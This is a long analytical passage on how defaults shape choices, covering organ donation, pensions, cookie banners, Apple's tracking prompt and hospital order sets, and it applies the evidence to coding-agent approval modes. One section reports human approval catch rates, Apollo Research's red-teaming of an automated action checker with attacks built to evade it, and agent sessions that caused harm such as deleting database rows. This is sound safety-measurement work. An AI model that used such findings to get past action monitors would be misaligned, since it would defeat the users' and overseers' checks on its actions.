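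*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 countries that kept opt-in laws to estimate what would have happened without a switch to opt-out. It also counts living donors, who usually give a kidney. The table shows the estimated change in annual donors per million people.

| Country | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | +5.2 | −4.9 |
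| Wales | +4.9 | −3.6 |
| Netherlands | +1.6 | −2.2 |
| Scotland | −0.6 | −5.6 |
| Slovakia | −0.7 | −3.8 |
| England | −3.3 | −7.4 |
| Average | +1.2 | −4.6 |

Deceased donors rose by an average of about 7%, which was not statistically significant. Argentina and Wales had statistically significant rises and England had a statistically significant fall, so the average may hide real differences between countries. Living donors fell by an average of 29%, which was statistically significant. In surveys and experiments, Güntürkün and colleagues found that people under an opt-out rule were more likely to think that enough organs were available, and less willing to donate to friends or strangers.

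Another possible explanation is a shortage of organs from deceased donors. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (Felder and Abbasi, 2025) attributes half of the higher living-donation rate in opt-in countries to a real shortage of these organs, which leads relatives to donate instead. But if switching to opt-out barely raised the supply, this can't explain much of the fall in living donation after a switch. The pandemic is a more serious complication, because only England, Scotland and the Netherlands had statistically significant falls of their own, and all three switched in 2020 or 2021. The comparison countries went through the pandemic too, but if it disrupted transplants less there, the difference would look like an effect of the law.

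### Families and hospitals

For organs to be donated after death, the donor must die in circumstances that keep them usable, hospital staff must identify her in time, and her family must usually agree. Kessler and Roth cite an estimate that only 1.5% of deaths in the United States meet the medical requirements. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports 27,865 audited hospital deaths in England in 2025, including 5,714 potential donors. That year 1,207 people became donors. A consent default directly changes only one of the conditions for donation, and families can overrule the default.

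England introduced opt-out organ donation in May 2020, and Jansen and colleagues found that fewer than half of families agree to donation when the law merely presumes consent. Families have some reason to hesitate, because a person who never objected may have approved of donation or may never have thought about it. Kessler and Roth asked 803 people what the next of kin should do in various cases. About 94% favoured donation if the dead person had registered, compared with 38% if the person had left an opt-in box blank and 27% if the person had answered no. People evidently treat silence as weak evidence of what someone wanted. An opt-out law records nearly everyone as consenting because it counts silence as consent, so families can learn little from the record about what the person wanted.

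McLaughlin and Mays (2024), in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, blame several features of England's reform. Parliament wanted to respect both the dead person's decision and the family's power to override it, and the resulting system did neither well. Officials added presumed consent to the old opt-in procedures instead of replacing them, and the public never saw presumed consent as equal to a registered yes. McLaughlin and Mays think a health service's capacity, including specialist staff and intensive care beds, matters more than the exact terms of the law.

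The share of English families who agreed to donation fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. The official evaluation concluded that the law probably didn't cause this. The pandemic began just before the switch, and public opinion of the health service later worsened. Wales switched in 2015, and *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation* reports a consent rate there of 61% in the first 18 months, up from a low of 46% the year before. But consent also rose in the rest of the United Kingdom, where the law hadn't changed, from 59% to 63% over a similar period.

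The Netherlands asked every adult to record a decision about organ donation and registered those who didn't reply as having "no objection". Among all potential donors, consent rose only from about 34% before the reform to 36% after it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The share of families who agreed to donation rose more, from 42% in 2019 to 56% in 2025. That increase is misleading because many more people had used the new register to say no, and doctors no longer approached many of their families. Refusals that would once have lowered the family rate were therefore not counted in it.

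The number of Dutch donors rose to a record 360 in 2024, although overall consent hardly changed. Jansen and colleagues attribute the rise partly to donation after euthanasia and to better ways of preserving organs.

### How retirement savings leak away

A default can determine what is recorded without producing the intended result. With organ donation, whether the record leads to a donation also depends on other people and institutions. In a pension scheme, employees can undo the default's effect themselves.

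Automatic enrolment greatly raises participation in the first months of a job, but its purpose is to leave people with more money in retirement. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared about 62,000 employees at nine US firms, hired in the year after an automatic policy began, with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Some firms introduced automatic enrolment, some introduced auto-escalation, and some introduced both together. Auto-escalation raises an employee's contribution by 1% of pay each year unless she opts out.

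For each employee, Choi and colleagues calculated the savings she would still have after leaving the firm. They converted this into the constant share of pay that would have produced the same savings, and assumed she would behave the same way in every later job. In the table, the estimated gain shrinks as they count more of what happens over time.

| What the estimate takes into account | Automatic enrolment alone | Auto-escalation added later |
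|---|---|---|
| First year, assuming 85% accept escalation | not applicable | 1.82% of income |
| First year, with actual acceptance | 2.20% of income | 0.82% |
| Employees' own changes over five years | 1.84% | 0.66% |
| Employer contributions lost on leaving | 1.48% | 0.60% |
| Withdrawals | 0.62% | 0.23% |

The gain from automatic enrolment first shrinks because employees hired under the opt-in rule catch up by joining late and raising their contributions faster.

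Job changes cause the next loss. At several of the firms, employees kept the employer's contributions only if they stayed for more than three years, but between 43% and 90% of new staff left within five years. Some left before automatic enrolment had taken effect. Under auto-escalation, a person who moves to a new employer also starts again at the lowest contribution rate.

Withdrawals reduce savings the most. When employees left, they cashed out 42% of their balances on average. The employer could pay out a balance under $1,000 without asking the employee, and more than 90% of the money in these accounts left the retirement system. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts because it brings in people who would otherwise have saved nothing and who often leave soon afterwards. The groups under automatic policies therefore cashed out a larger share of their savings than the earlier groups.

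Auto-escalation loses much of its effect sooner, because many people opt out. Earlier research had found acceptance of about 85%, but in a wider sample of 21 firms, Choi and colleagues found that 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Many of those who accepted would have raised their contributions anyway.

The lasting gain of about 0.6% of income still equals about a fifth of what employees saved under the earlier rule. Estimates for the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment ranged from 0.1% to 1.4%, so another sample could give a noticeably different average. Not all the withdrawn money is wasted, since some people need it between jobs. But an employer who looked only at participation would have missed nearly all of these losses.

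### Approving without checking

A cautious approval default guarantees only that a prompt appears before the agent acts. The prompt prevents harm only if the user reads it, recognises the danger and refuses. If she approves without reading, her approval is weak evidence that the action was safe, much as presumed consent is weak evidence of what a dead person wanted.

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that measured how often people get through all three steps. A research vendor recruited the testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The dangerous command appeared only in the text of the prompt, so nothing harmful ran if a tester approved it.

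Anthropic's figures for where the testers and auto mode disagreed show what lies behind their catch rates of 13.6% and 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Sending every command through both checks would have stopped 943 of them, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so in this experiment human approval added almost nothing to the automated check.

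Auto mode's catch rate stayed level throughout a session, while the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but part of the fall may reflect which testers got that far. Anthropic does not say that it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached fifty prompts may have been those who had clicked through quickly from the start.

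The results probably understate how careful developers are with their own work, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and may have assumed that the vendor would not let them do any damage. Other features of the design tend to overstate it, since people who know they are being evaluated often take more care, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to spot than a harmful one that looks routine.

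The experiment also leaves out false alarms. A checker that blocked every action would have scored 100%, so a catch rate means little without the rate at which the same checker blocks harmless commands. Anthropic paid for the study while preparing to make auto mode the default, which gave it an interest in the result. It also chose the commands and the comparison, and different commands could have narrowed the gap. These choices seem unlikely to explain all of the difference between 14% and 89%, but the exact figures can't be assumed to hold in ordinary use.

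### Better measures of oversight

Oversight can improve even as fewer users keep a cautious setting. In a hypothetical example, all users encounter the same number of dangerous commands. People in Manual catch 13.6% of them, auto mode catches 89%, and bypass mode catches none, so more are caught when users switch from Manual to auto.

| Users in Manual | Mode everyone else uses | Dangerous commands stopped |
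|---|---|---|
| 60% | Auto mode | 44% |
| 20% | Auto mode | 74% |
| 60% | Bypass | 8% |
| 20% | Bypass | 3% |

A drop in Manual's share from 60% to 20% raises protection if people move to auto mode and lowers it if they move to bypass. Even when most users keep the cautious setting, more than nine in ten dangerous commands can go unstopped.

The rate at which users refuse prompts is not a much better measure. If a company stops asking about harmless commands, the refusal rate among the remaining prompts will rise even if nobody reads more carefully. The Dutch family consent rate rose in a similar way when doctors stopped approaching families who were likely to refuse.

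A more direct measure is the share of planted dangerous prompts that people refuse, reported with the share of harmless prompts they refuse by mistake. A company could run Anthropic's test with consenting developers working on their own projects, which would remove the main doubt about the original. It should place the prompts at random points, so that any decline over a session reflects the number of prompts and not the kind of person who sees many of them.

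For an automated checker, the equivalent is its miss rate on attacks its developers have never seen. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked auto mode with made-up harmful actions, and Anthropic strengthened the checker in response. Apollo then tested it again with attacks withheld from Anthropic. The checker caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to get through, so the miss rate for an agent's ordinary mistakes could be quite different.

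Approval is meant to prevent serious harm that the user did not ask for, so the most relevant measure is how often sessions end in such harm. Anthropic had a model grade the severity of harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 on a ten-point scale. Harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Those percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review. If it flagged one manual session in 1,000 but one auto mode session in 200, serious harm would be about twice as common in auto mode overall, despite the lower percentage. Users also chose their own modes and may have used manual mode for their riskiest work. Grading a random sample of all sessions would solve the flagging problem, but only assigning modes randomly would separate the effect of the mode from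 the kind of work people do in it.

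## Privacy settings and who designs the way out

A company that asks website visitors for permission to use their data usually earns more if they agree. It also writes the question, picks the preselected answer and decides how many clicks a refusal takes. Researchers have measured how much each of these choices changes visitors' answers.

### Wording and the preselected answer

In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse separated the effect of a default from the effect of wording. At the end of an online health survey, they asked people whether they would accept invitations to more surveys. Some read "Notify me about more health surveys", and others read "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys". In the first experiment, 277 people saw one of these sentences beside a single box, either ticked or empty. In the second, 235 people answered yes or no, with one answer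 or neither preselected. The table shows how many agreed to further contact.

| Format and wording | Refusal by default | No default | Consent by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, "Notify me" | 48.2% | not tested | 73.8% |
| Box, "Do NOT notify me" | 69.2% | not tested | 96.3% |
| Yes or no, "Notify me" | 59.9% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Yes or no, "Do NOT notify me" | 44.2% | 70.8% | 76.9% |

The default moved consent by 26 to 33 percentage points in every row. When people had to answer for themselves, nearly as many agreed as when consent was the default. Most of them probably didn't mind being contacted, since they had just volunteered for a survey.

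The highest consent rate, 96.3%, came from an empty box beside "Do NOT notify me". Leaving the box empty counted as agreeing, even though an empty box looks neutral. Bellman, Johnson and Lohse's *On site* concluded that a company could get consent from nearly every visitor with the right combination of wording and default.

The effect of the wording is harder to interpret. "Do NOT notify me" raised consent by more than 20 points when people saw a box, but lowered it by 12 to 18 points when they answered yes or no. Some people who wanted more surveys may have missed the "NOT" and answered "yes", which counted as a refusal.

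A much larger replication supports that explanation. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) put the yes-or-no version to 1,920 Americans on Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks. Consent was 91.7% under "Notify me" and 28.9% under "Do NOT notify me". The pattern reversed when they offered about half of these people information on organ donation, which fewer wanted. This time 24.9% agreed under "Send me" and 64.6% under "Do NOT send me". If three-quarters of participants had overlooked the "NOT" both times, consent under the negative wording would have been about 29% and 63%, close to the actual results. Much of the consent and refusal recorded under the negative wording may therefore have been the opposite of what people meant.

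The default effect on survey invitations disappeared in the replication (60.5% under consent by default, 61.1% under refusal by default). These participants earn money from surveys, and under the clear wording 89% agreed even when refusal was preselected, so the default could have changed few people's answers. The original 30-point effect may also have been partly luck, because that second experiment had only about 40 people per version. Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated Johnson and Goldstein's hypothetical choice about organ donation, and the default effect shrank from 40 points to 11.

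### Cookie banners

Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers use them to follow people from site to site. European law requires consent for any cookie that a site doesn't strictly need, so the legal default is no tracking. But each website chooses its own consent notice.

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested different cookie consent notices on 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site. One notice listed categories of cookies with a box for each. Among visitors who answered it, 83.55% accepted every category when the boxes were already ticked, compared with 0.16% when they were empty. In records from about 2,000 websites, Cookiebot, which supplies consent notices, found rates of 98.84% with ticked boxes and 5.59% with empty ones.

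Those percentages leave out most visitors, who ignored the notice. Among all visitors, about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty. The site's software could block cookies until a visitor agreed, so the ticked boxes worked like the preselected "Allow Once" in a permission prompt.

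Smaller design changes also affected how people responded. When the notice had only an "Accept" button, giving the button a bright colour raised acceptance on phones from 39.2% to 50.8%. About 37% of visitors responded to a notice in a box at the bottom left, which covered what they were reading, but only 2.9% responded to a thin bar at the top.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined how easily visitors could refuse consent on 680 popular British websites that used one of five common consent tools. Half had no button for rejecting everything, and only 12.6% made rejecting everything as easy as accepting it. The researchers then had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that showed consent notices as they browsed normally. Moving the "reject all" button from the first page of the notice to the second raised consent by 22 to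 23 percentage points.

One extra click takes little effort, so effort alone probably doesn't explain the change. Participants rarely looked past the first page, where 93% of their interactions took place. Some said the notice had forced them to accept, although they could have refused on the next page. They may not have known that they could refuse.

Listing the purposes of data collection on the first page lowered consent by 9 points, and listing the companies that would receive the data lowered it by 20. A website that wants consent has good reason to keep those lists off the first page. Regulators sometimes intervene, and *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions a €150 million fine for Google over a refusal option that visitors could see only after clicking through to a second layer.

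### Apple's tracking prompt

Until April 2021, iPhone apps could track people across other companies' apps and websites unless users found a setting to limit it. Since then, apps have had to ask first, and Apple, rather than the company that wants the data, controls the design of the prompt. *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026) describes the rules. The prompt offers "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track", each of which takes one tap. An app can show it only once, and its maker may not reward people who agree or withhold features from people who refuse. Users can also block all such requests in advance.

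Rijo cites an estimate that the share of trackable users in the United States fell from 72.6% to 17.9%. The underlying study, *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, used billions of ad impressions in 19 countries to measure the share of advertising traffic rather than users, so people who see many ads count for more.

More recent figures are higher. Adjust, which measures app advertising, put the worldwide opt-in rate at 38% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Adjust Report*. It had reported 16% in May 2021 and 25% in 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. AppsFlyer, a competitor, found rates in 2025 of just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany, IT Brief UK reported.

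Opt-in rates of this kind usually cover only people who saw the prompt, in apps that use the measuring company's software. If an app shows the prompt to 60% of its users and half of those people allow tracking, the opt-in rate is 50%, but the app can track only 30% of its users. The 38% and the 17.9% therefore measure different things, and neither is the share of all iPhone owners who would agree to tracking if asked.

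The rise from 16% to 38% still suggests that Apple's default has less effect than it once did. Adjust attributes the rise to more users seeing the value of personalised adverts, though it sells services to advertisers and has an interest in that explanation. App makers have also had five years to get better at asking for permission. Apple lets them choose when the prompt appears and write the line that explains why they want the data.

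Apple has a stake in how these prompts are designed because it also sells advertising, and it uses a different prompt to ask for permission to personalise its own adverts. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed one prompt or the other to 11,000 adults in the United States and Britain. The prompt Apple requires of other companies lowered agreement by 12.4 points compared with Apple's own, though the study measured survey answers rather than choices on people's phones. *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a comparison of the layouts in which the refusal button is at the top of the prompt for other companies and at the bottom of Apple's. If the 12.4-point difference holds on real phones, wording as mild as Apple's own would raise Adjust's rate only to about 50%.

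Germany's competition regulator has made Apple change the prompt. According to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), Apple must remove the word "tracking" and a raised-hand warning symbol, and let app makers use up to 4,000 characters to argue for consent. Rijo (2026), in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*, adds that, from iOS 27.2, apps in the EU may ask again one year after a refusal. If opt-in rates then rise faster there than elsewhere, the difference will give some idea of how much Apple's wording and its limit of one request had lowered them.

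### A change of default compared with a stated choice

A field experiment on search engines comes closer to showing what people would choose after trying both options, which the cookie experiments and Apple's figures don't show. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recorded the searches that 1,461 Americans made on their own computers over more than two months. About 96% of them normally used Google, and the researchers randomly assigned these Google users to several groups.

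| What Google users received | Share of searches on Bing at the end |
|---|---|
| No change | about 1% |
| A request to choose their default | 2.5% |
| Payment to use Bing for 14 days, then a request to choose | 22% |
| $10 to make Bing their default for 2 days, then nothing | 40% |

When asked to choose, nearly everyone stayed with Google. That result alone doesn't show that people simply preferred Google and that its position as the default hardly mattered. Of the people who took the $10 and made Bing their default for two days, 46% were still using it two months later, although they could have changed back at any time.

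In an exit survey of people who had kept Bing, 42% said they forgot to change back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to keep it. The 14-day group helps to check these answers, because the researchers made its members choose again after the payments ended. About 35% of those who had taken the 14-day offer and met its terms were using Bing at the end, compared with 46% for the two-day offer. The 11-point gap is an estimate of how many people stayed through inattention, and it would account for about a quarter of those who kept Bing after the two-day offer. The estimate is rough because the default-change group had 136 members and the shorter offer attracted more people, who may have differed from those willing to switch for two weeks.

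In the statistical model Allcott and colleagues fitted to these results, switching costs are negligible and 34% of users never pay attention to the choice. The model also treats learning by use as a separate cause. Google users who tried Bing for two weeks rated it about 0.6 standard deviations higher than before, and two-thirds of those who chose to keep it said it was better than they had expected. They had sincerely chosen Google earlier without knowing much about Bing.

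The experiment doesn't show what happens when a company imposes a new default on everyone, because people agreed to this change for money and those most attached to Google could refuse. Even with a $25 payment, about a quarter of searches stayed on Google during the payment period, while $1 was enough to move 31% to Bing. An imposed default would also apply to the people who refused the money, and they would probably switch back sooner.

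Learning by use is also less reliable when a choice's harms are rare or hard to see. A person can judge a search engine within days because she sees the results of every search. Someone who allows tracking sees the convenience at once but may never find out where her data went. A developer who stops approving an agent's actions sees the time saved long before she sees a rare accident. After a month, each may prefer the looser setting because she has experienced only its benefits.

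### Whether people who keep a loose default care about privacy

Companies that collect data sometimes point out that few users change their privacy settings. They argue that changing the settings is easy and anyone who cared would do it, so people who leave them alone must not care.

The cookie experiment directly tests this reasoning. Visitors saw ticked or empty boxes at random, so the two groups cared about privacy equally on average. If leaving the boxes ticked proved indifference, then leaving them empty would prove concern, and the same public would be both 84% indifferent and more than 99% concerned. Similar numbers of people answered each notice, so differences in who answered are unlikely to explain the contrast. The argument also fails in reverse, because keeping a protective default doesn't show that people care about privacy.

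Many people may have no settled privacy preference that a setting could reveal. Johnson and colleagues argue that people often work out what they want only when asked, and that the form of the question influences their answer. Willis observes in *Why Not Privacy by Default?* that most consumers oppose tracking but want many of the benefits it can bring. A person with both wishes can sincerely accept one notice and refuse the next.

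After the consent experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, participants saw a chart of their own answers and said how well it matched their ideal settings. Of the 30 people in the paper's breakdown, 5 agreed or strongly agreed that it matched, 11 somewhat agreed, 3 were neutral and 11 disagreed to some degree. The researchers count everyone but the first 5 as a mismatch, which seems too strict for people who somewhat agreed. Even counting only those who disagreed, more than a third said their answers didn't match their ideal settings. Some participants blamed the design of the notices, and some didn't know what their ideal settings were.

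False beliefs also matter. When Utz and colleagues asked visitors what would happen if they declined cookies, 28 of the 94 who replied expected to lose access to the website. A person who accepts for that reason is agreeing to cookies to keep access she would have had anyway.

Some people do prefer convenience. Four participants in the study by Nouwens and colleagues accepted every notice because, they said, they cared little about privacy and wanted the window gone, and they were content with their record afterwards. Under Apple's prompt, more than a third of people allow tracking, even though refusing takes the same single tap and app makers are not allowed to penalize it. When Utz and colleagues gave "Accept" and "Decline" equal prominence, more visitors accepted than declined. Others felt strongly enough to refuse despite the extra effort. About as many visitors declined when it took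 five or six extra clicks as when it took one.

A loose privacy setting is therefore weak evidence of what a user wants. The user may prefer it, may never have seen the choice, or may have misunderstood it. Similarly, a company that finds most of its agent's users on auto-approve learns little about how much they care about safety. Better evidence would come from having users actively choose between equally prominent options, then asking them some weeks later whether they still stand by their choice.

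### Control over the way out

European cookie law and Apple's rule both set a default of no tracking without consent. Under the law, websites design their own consent screens, and many have used pre-ticked boxes and hidden options to refuse to get people to agree. App makers have to use Apple's prompt, and after five years most people who see it still refuse. Other differences may also affect how many people agree. Cookie notices appear far more often than Apple's prompt, which may wear people down, and Apple had its own reasons to discourage agreement. But the randomised studies found that pre-ticking boxes and hiding the option to refuse can each move consent by 20 percentage points or more, so control over the screen probably accounts for much of the difference. Banks that earned overdraft fees were in the same position as the websites when regulators set a protective default for their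 customers.

A protective default is therefore likely to last longer when a third party controls how people switch it off than when the party that gains from the switch does. The maker of a coding agent usually sets the cautious default, writes the permission prompt and chooses the options it offers, unless a company administrator has fixed the mode. The maker's interests are mixed, and switching to auto mode may make some users safer, but no outside party limits how often the maker can suggest the switch. Under the new European rules, an app maker must wait a year after a refusal before asking again, but a developer in Manual mode who declines auto mode in one prompt can be offered it again in the next.

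## Expert and technically skilled users

Most people in the studies of pensions, drug plans and cookie notices knew little about the choice they faced. Developers know a great deal about software, so defaults might influence them less, but that depends on what kind of knowledge they have.

### Three kinds of expertise

*Subject knowledge* means knowing what the options do and their likely results. For an approval mode, this includes knowing what a command could damage and how often the agent chooses a bad one. Someone with a *settled preference* already knows what they want from the choice. *Operating knowledge* means knowing that the setting exists and how to change it.

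People often have one kind of expertise without the others. A human resources assistant who processes pension forms all day may not know what contribution rate would suit her, and an economist who studies pensions may never have found her own employer's form.

In the formula for leaving a default, operating knowledge lowers *m*, the mechanical effort of switching. A settled preference lowers *k*, the effort of deciding, and makes the default less likely to change what a person thinks she wants. Subject knowledge lowers both *k* and *e*, since someone who can judge the options needs less guidance from whoever set the default. In Altmann and colleagues' card game, players with better information than the setter nearly always overruled a default that contradicted that information.

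Suppose an employee has a β of 0.6, values the effort of filling in forms at $10 and of thinking through the choice at $20, and values leaving the default $20 less because she trusts her employer. She leaves the default only if she expects to gain more than $70. Operating knowledge that removes all the form-filling lowers this threshold to about $53. Subject knowledge that reduces the thinking to $5 and removes the need for her employer's opinion lowers it from $70 to $25.

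Expertise does little to prevent inattention. It should therefore weaken a default that people keep because changing it takes effort or because they take it as a recommendation, but have much less effect on one they keep because they overlook it.

### Carbon offsets for environmental economists

Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2011), in *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*, tested a default on environmental economists, who knew the subject unusually well. The economists were registering online for a 2008 conference in Gothenburg, and those who were flying could pay to offset their carbon emissions. The offset cost €10 from within Europe and €40 from elsewhere. The website randomly preselected paying, not paying or neither, and nobody could finish registering without an answer. The table shows how many of the 240 economists paid.

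| Preselected answer | All flights | Within Europe (€10) | Outside Europe (€40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 43.2% | 54.7% | 14.3% |
| Don't pay | 39.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| None | 46.8% | 55.6% | 34.4% |

The default changed the overall share of people who paid by only 4 percentage points, and among those flying from outside Europe, fewer paid when paying was preselected. None of the differences between the versions was statistically significant. Löfgren and colleagues conclude that default effects weaken with experience.

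The experiment included no novices, so this conclusion depends on comparing its results with earlier studies of different people and choices. With about 80 economists per version, the true effect could plausibly be between −11 and +19 points. This range excludes an effect as large as the 27-point average in research on defaults, but not a moderate one.

The economists understood carbon pricing, and many had probably decided long before the experiment whether offsets were worth buying. The researchers excluded 41 people who had already offset their trips, some of whom must have had very settled preferences. The experiment can't show whether the rest resisted the default because of their knowledge of the subject or because they had already decided about offsets.

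### Preset orders in hospitals

Preset options in hospital software often change what doctors order, despite their expertise. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, covers nine changes of default, all of which shifted orders in the intended direction. Several of the underlying studies were at serious risk of bias, but one has an unusually convincing design because the hospital later reversed the change. Doctors there ordered a platelet count after a blood transfusion for 7% of patients. The figure rose to 59.4% when the hospital made the test the default and fell to 7.5% when it removed the default. An unrelated trend is unlikely to explain both the rise and the fall.

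Doctors don't seem to stop following defaults quickly either. Three of the studies in the review collected data for a year or more, and all three found a lasting effect.

The effect is smaller in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, a randomised trial covering 21,331 opioid painkiller prescriptions at 36 clinical sites. A preset quantity of 10 tablets raised the share of prescriptions for 10 or fewer tablets by 7.6 percentage points. All the sites belonged to one medical centre. The comparison sites had a mixture of preset quantities and blank fields, so the trial doesn't show how the new default would compare with no default.

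*Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* compares prescriptions before and after an emergency department removed a preset quantity of 20 tablets and made prescribers enter a number. Tablets per prescription fell by 15%. In both emergency medicine and surgery, senior doctors reduced their quantities more than trainees did, and the surgical trainees showed no significant change. Trainees may have changed less because 20 tablets suited their patients, but the result does not support the idea that defaults mainly influence beginners.

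Many doctors are also unaware that defaults influence them. *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* reports on interviews with 16 ear, nose and throat surgeons after the preset number of opioid doses in their hospital's software was cut from 30 to 12. None had noticed the change. Ten had since written at least one prescription for exactly 12 doses, and some of those ten believed they hadn't. Some surgeons said such settings are powerful because overriding them takes time. Others said they trusted the preset number as a sign of what was appropriate, which is implied endorsement.

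A few extra steps can affect what doctors prescribe even when they already agree with the aim. *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool* (Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues, 2013) describes a British hospital where clinicians intended to use less starch, a fluid given by drip. The hospital removed starch from a prescribing template but left it available elsewhere in the system. Average use fell from 480 ml to 21 ml per patient. The data cover four years, so other changes in practice may have contributed. Removing an option from a template is also a stronger measure than changing which option is preselected.

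### Why doctors follow defaults that economists seem to ignore

Part of the contrast may come from the size of the studies. The 7.6-point effect in the opioid trial is well within the range consistent with the economists' results, so economists might respond to defaults about as much as those prescribers did. The 52-point rise in platelet counts is far outside that range and needs another explanation.

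Workload probably explains some of the difference between the economists and the doctors. The economists answered one question on one form, while a doctor fills in order after order with a patient waiting. In the experiments by White and colleagues, a default had much more influence on people who had two seconds to decide. A hurried doctor may also forget a follow-up test, however much medicine she knows, and preselecting the test means she doesn't have to remember it.

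The economists and doctors also had different stakes. An economist who left "pay" selected spent €10 or €40 of her own money and saw the price when she chose, whereas a doctor who prescribes two tablets too many spends nothing and may never learn that they went unused. The patient may have a lot at stake, but that affects the doctor's choice only if she thinks about it.

Doctors may also have weaker preferences about the exact number of tablets they prescribe. A surgeon can have firm views on pain relief and still see little difference between 10 tablets and 12. In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing*, a new default made prescriptions that followed national recommendations more common, but only at a site where they had been uncommon. Where most doctors already followed the recommendations, there was little for the default to change. The effect was similar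 for medical and surgical prescribers.

Finally, a hospital's preset dose looks like colleagues' considered opinion, possibly informed by a guideline the doctor hasn't read. The economists had no reason to think that the people who wrote a conference registration form knew more than they did about carbon offsets. None of these studies varied workload, stakes, preference or trust separately, so the relative importance of these factors is a guess. Together, though, the hospital results suggest that experts resist a default when they have both the time and a reason to apply their expertise to it.

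### Experts and an agent's proposals

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* reports a randomised trial in which Anthropic researchers Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the common assumption that experts who work with an agent still make the decisions that matter (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, 2026). Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used Claude Code to judge whether a farm advice programme was worth expanding. Four of the decisions along the way had two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which one each participant's agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 50%.

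The agent's proposal was closer to advice than to a default, but like a default, it took less thought to accept than to reject. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that in 39% of the decisions participants neither took a position nor asked for alternatives. When they had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, they switched 60% of the time.

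The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the farming question, so they had only part of the relevant knowledge. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With only 50 participants, the trial could have missed all but large differences between participants on these traits. Deferring to the agent was also fairly sensible. The same outlet reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that following the agent on a choice between two defensible methods did no obvious harm.

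Expertise seems to help more when an answer can be wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, though they finished less of the test.

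Some approval prompts raise a question with a right answer, such as whether a command would delete the wrong folder, and a skilled developer who reads the command may well find it. How much checking a project needs has no single right answer, and she may adopt the tool maker's view without noticing. The Transmitter describes a study in which experienced estate agents relied on a manipulated listing price as heavily as students did, but largely denied doing so. A developer's confidence that she chose her approval mode independently of the default is similarly weak evidence that she did.

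### Developers and their approval modes

Most developers can find an approval setting, and many have clear preferences about their tools. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 27% said they usually used their tool's default model, while 73% said they matched the model to the difficulty of the task. On these figures, the default determines the usual model for about a quarter of developers at most. But the developers were describing their own behaviour, and the surgeons show how mistaken people can be about whether they follow a default.

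Developers also see the quality and price of each model's answers, but not the accidents that a cautious mode prevents. So even developers who readily switch models might leave their approval mode unchanged if it did not interrupt them.

Approval prompts probably interrupt skilled users more often than novices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate users' apparent expertise in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each request led to about 12 actions by the agent in expert sessions and 5 in novice ones. A typical session contains about four requests, so if half of all actions needed approval, an expert would see 24 prompts per session and a novice 10. If changing the setting took two minutes and skipping twelve prompts saved that much time, an expert would recover the time in the first session and a novice in the second. Some of the difference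 in actions per request may be a result of turning off prompts, since people who have already done so can hand over larger jobs.

Skilled users are likely to leave a cautious default sooner than other users because switching takes them less effort, they rely less on the default as advice, and they see more approval prompts. These reasons apply even if they misjudge the danger.

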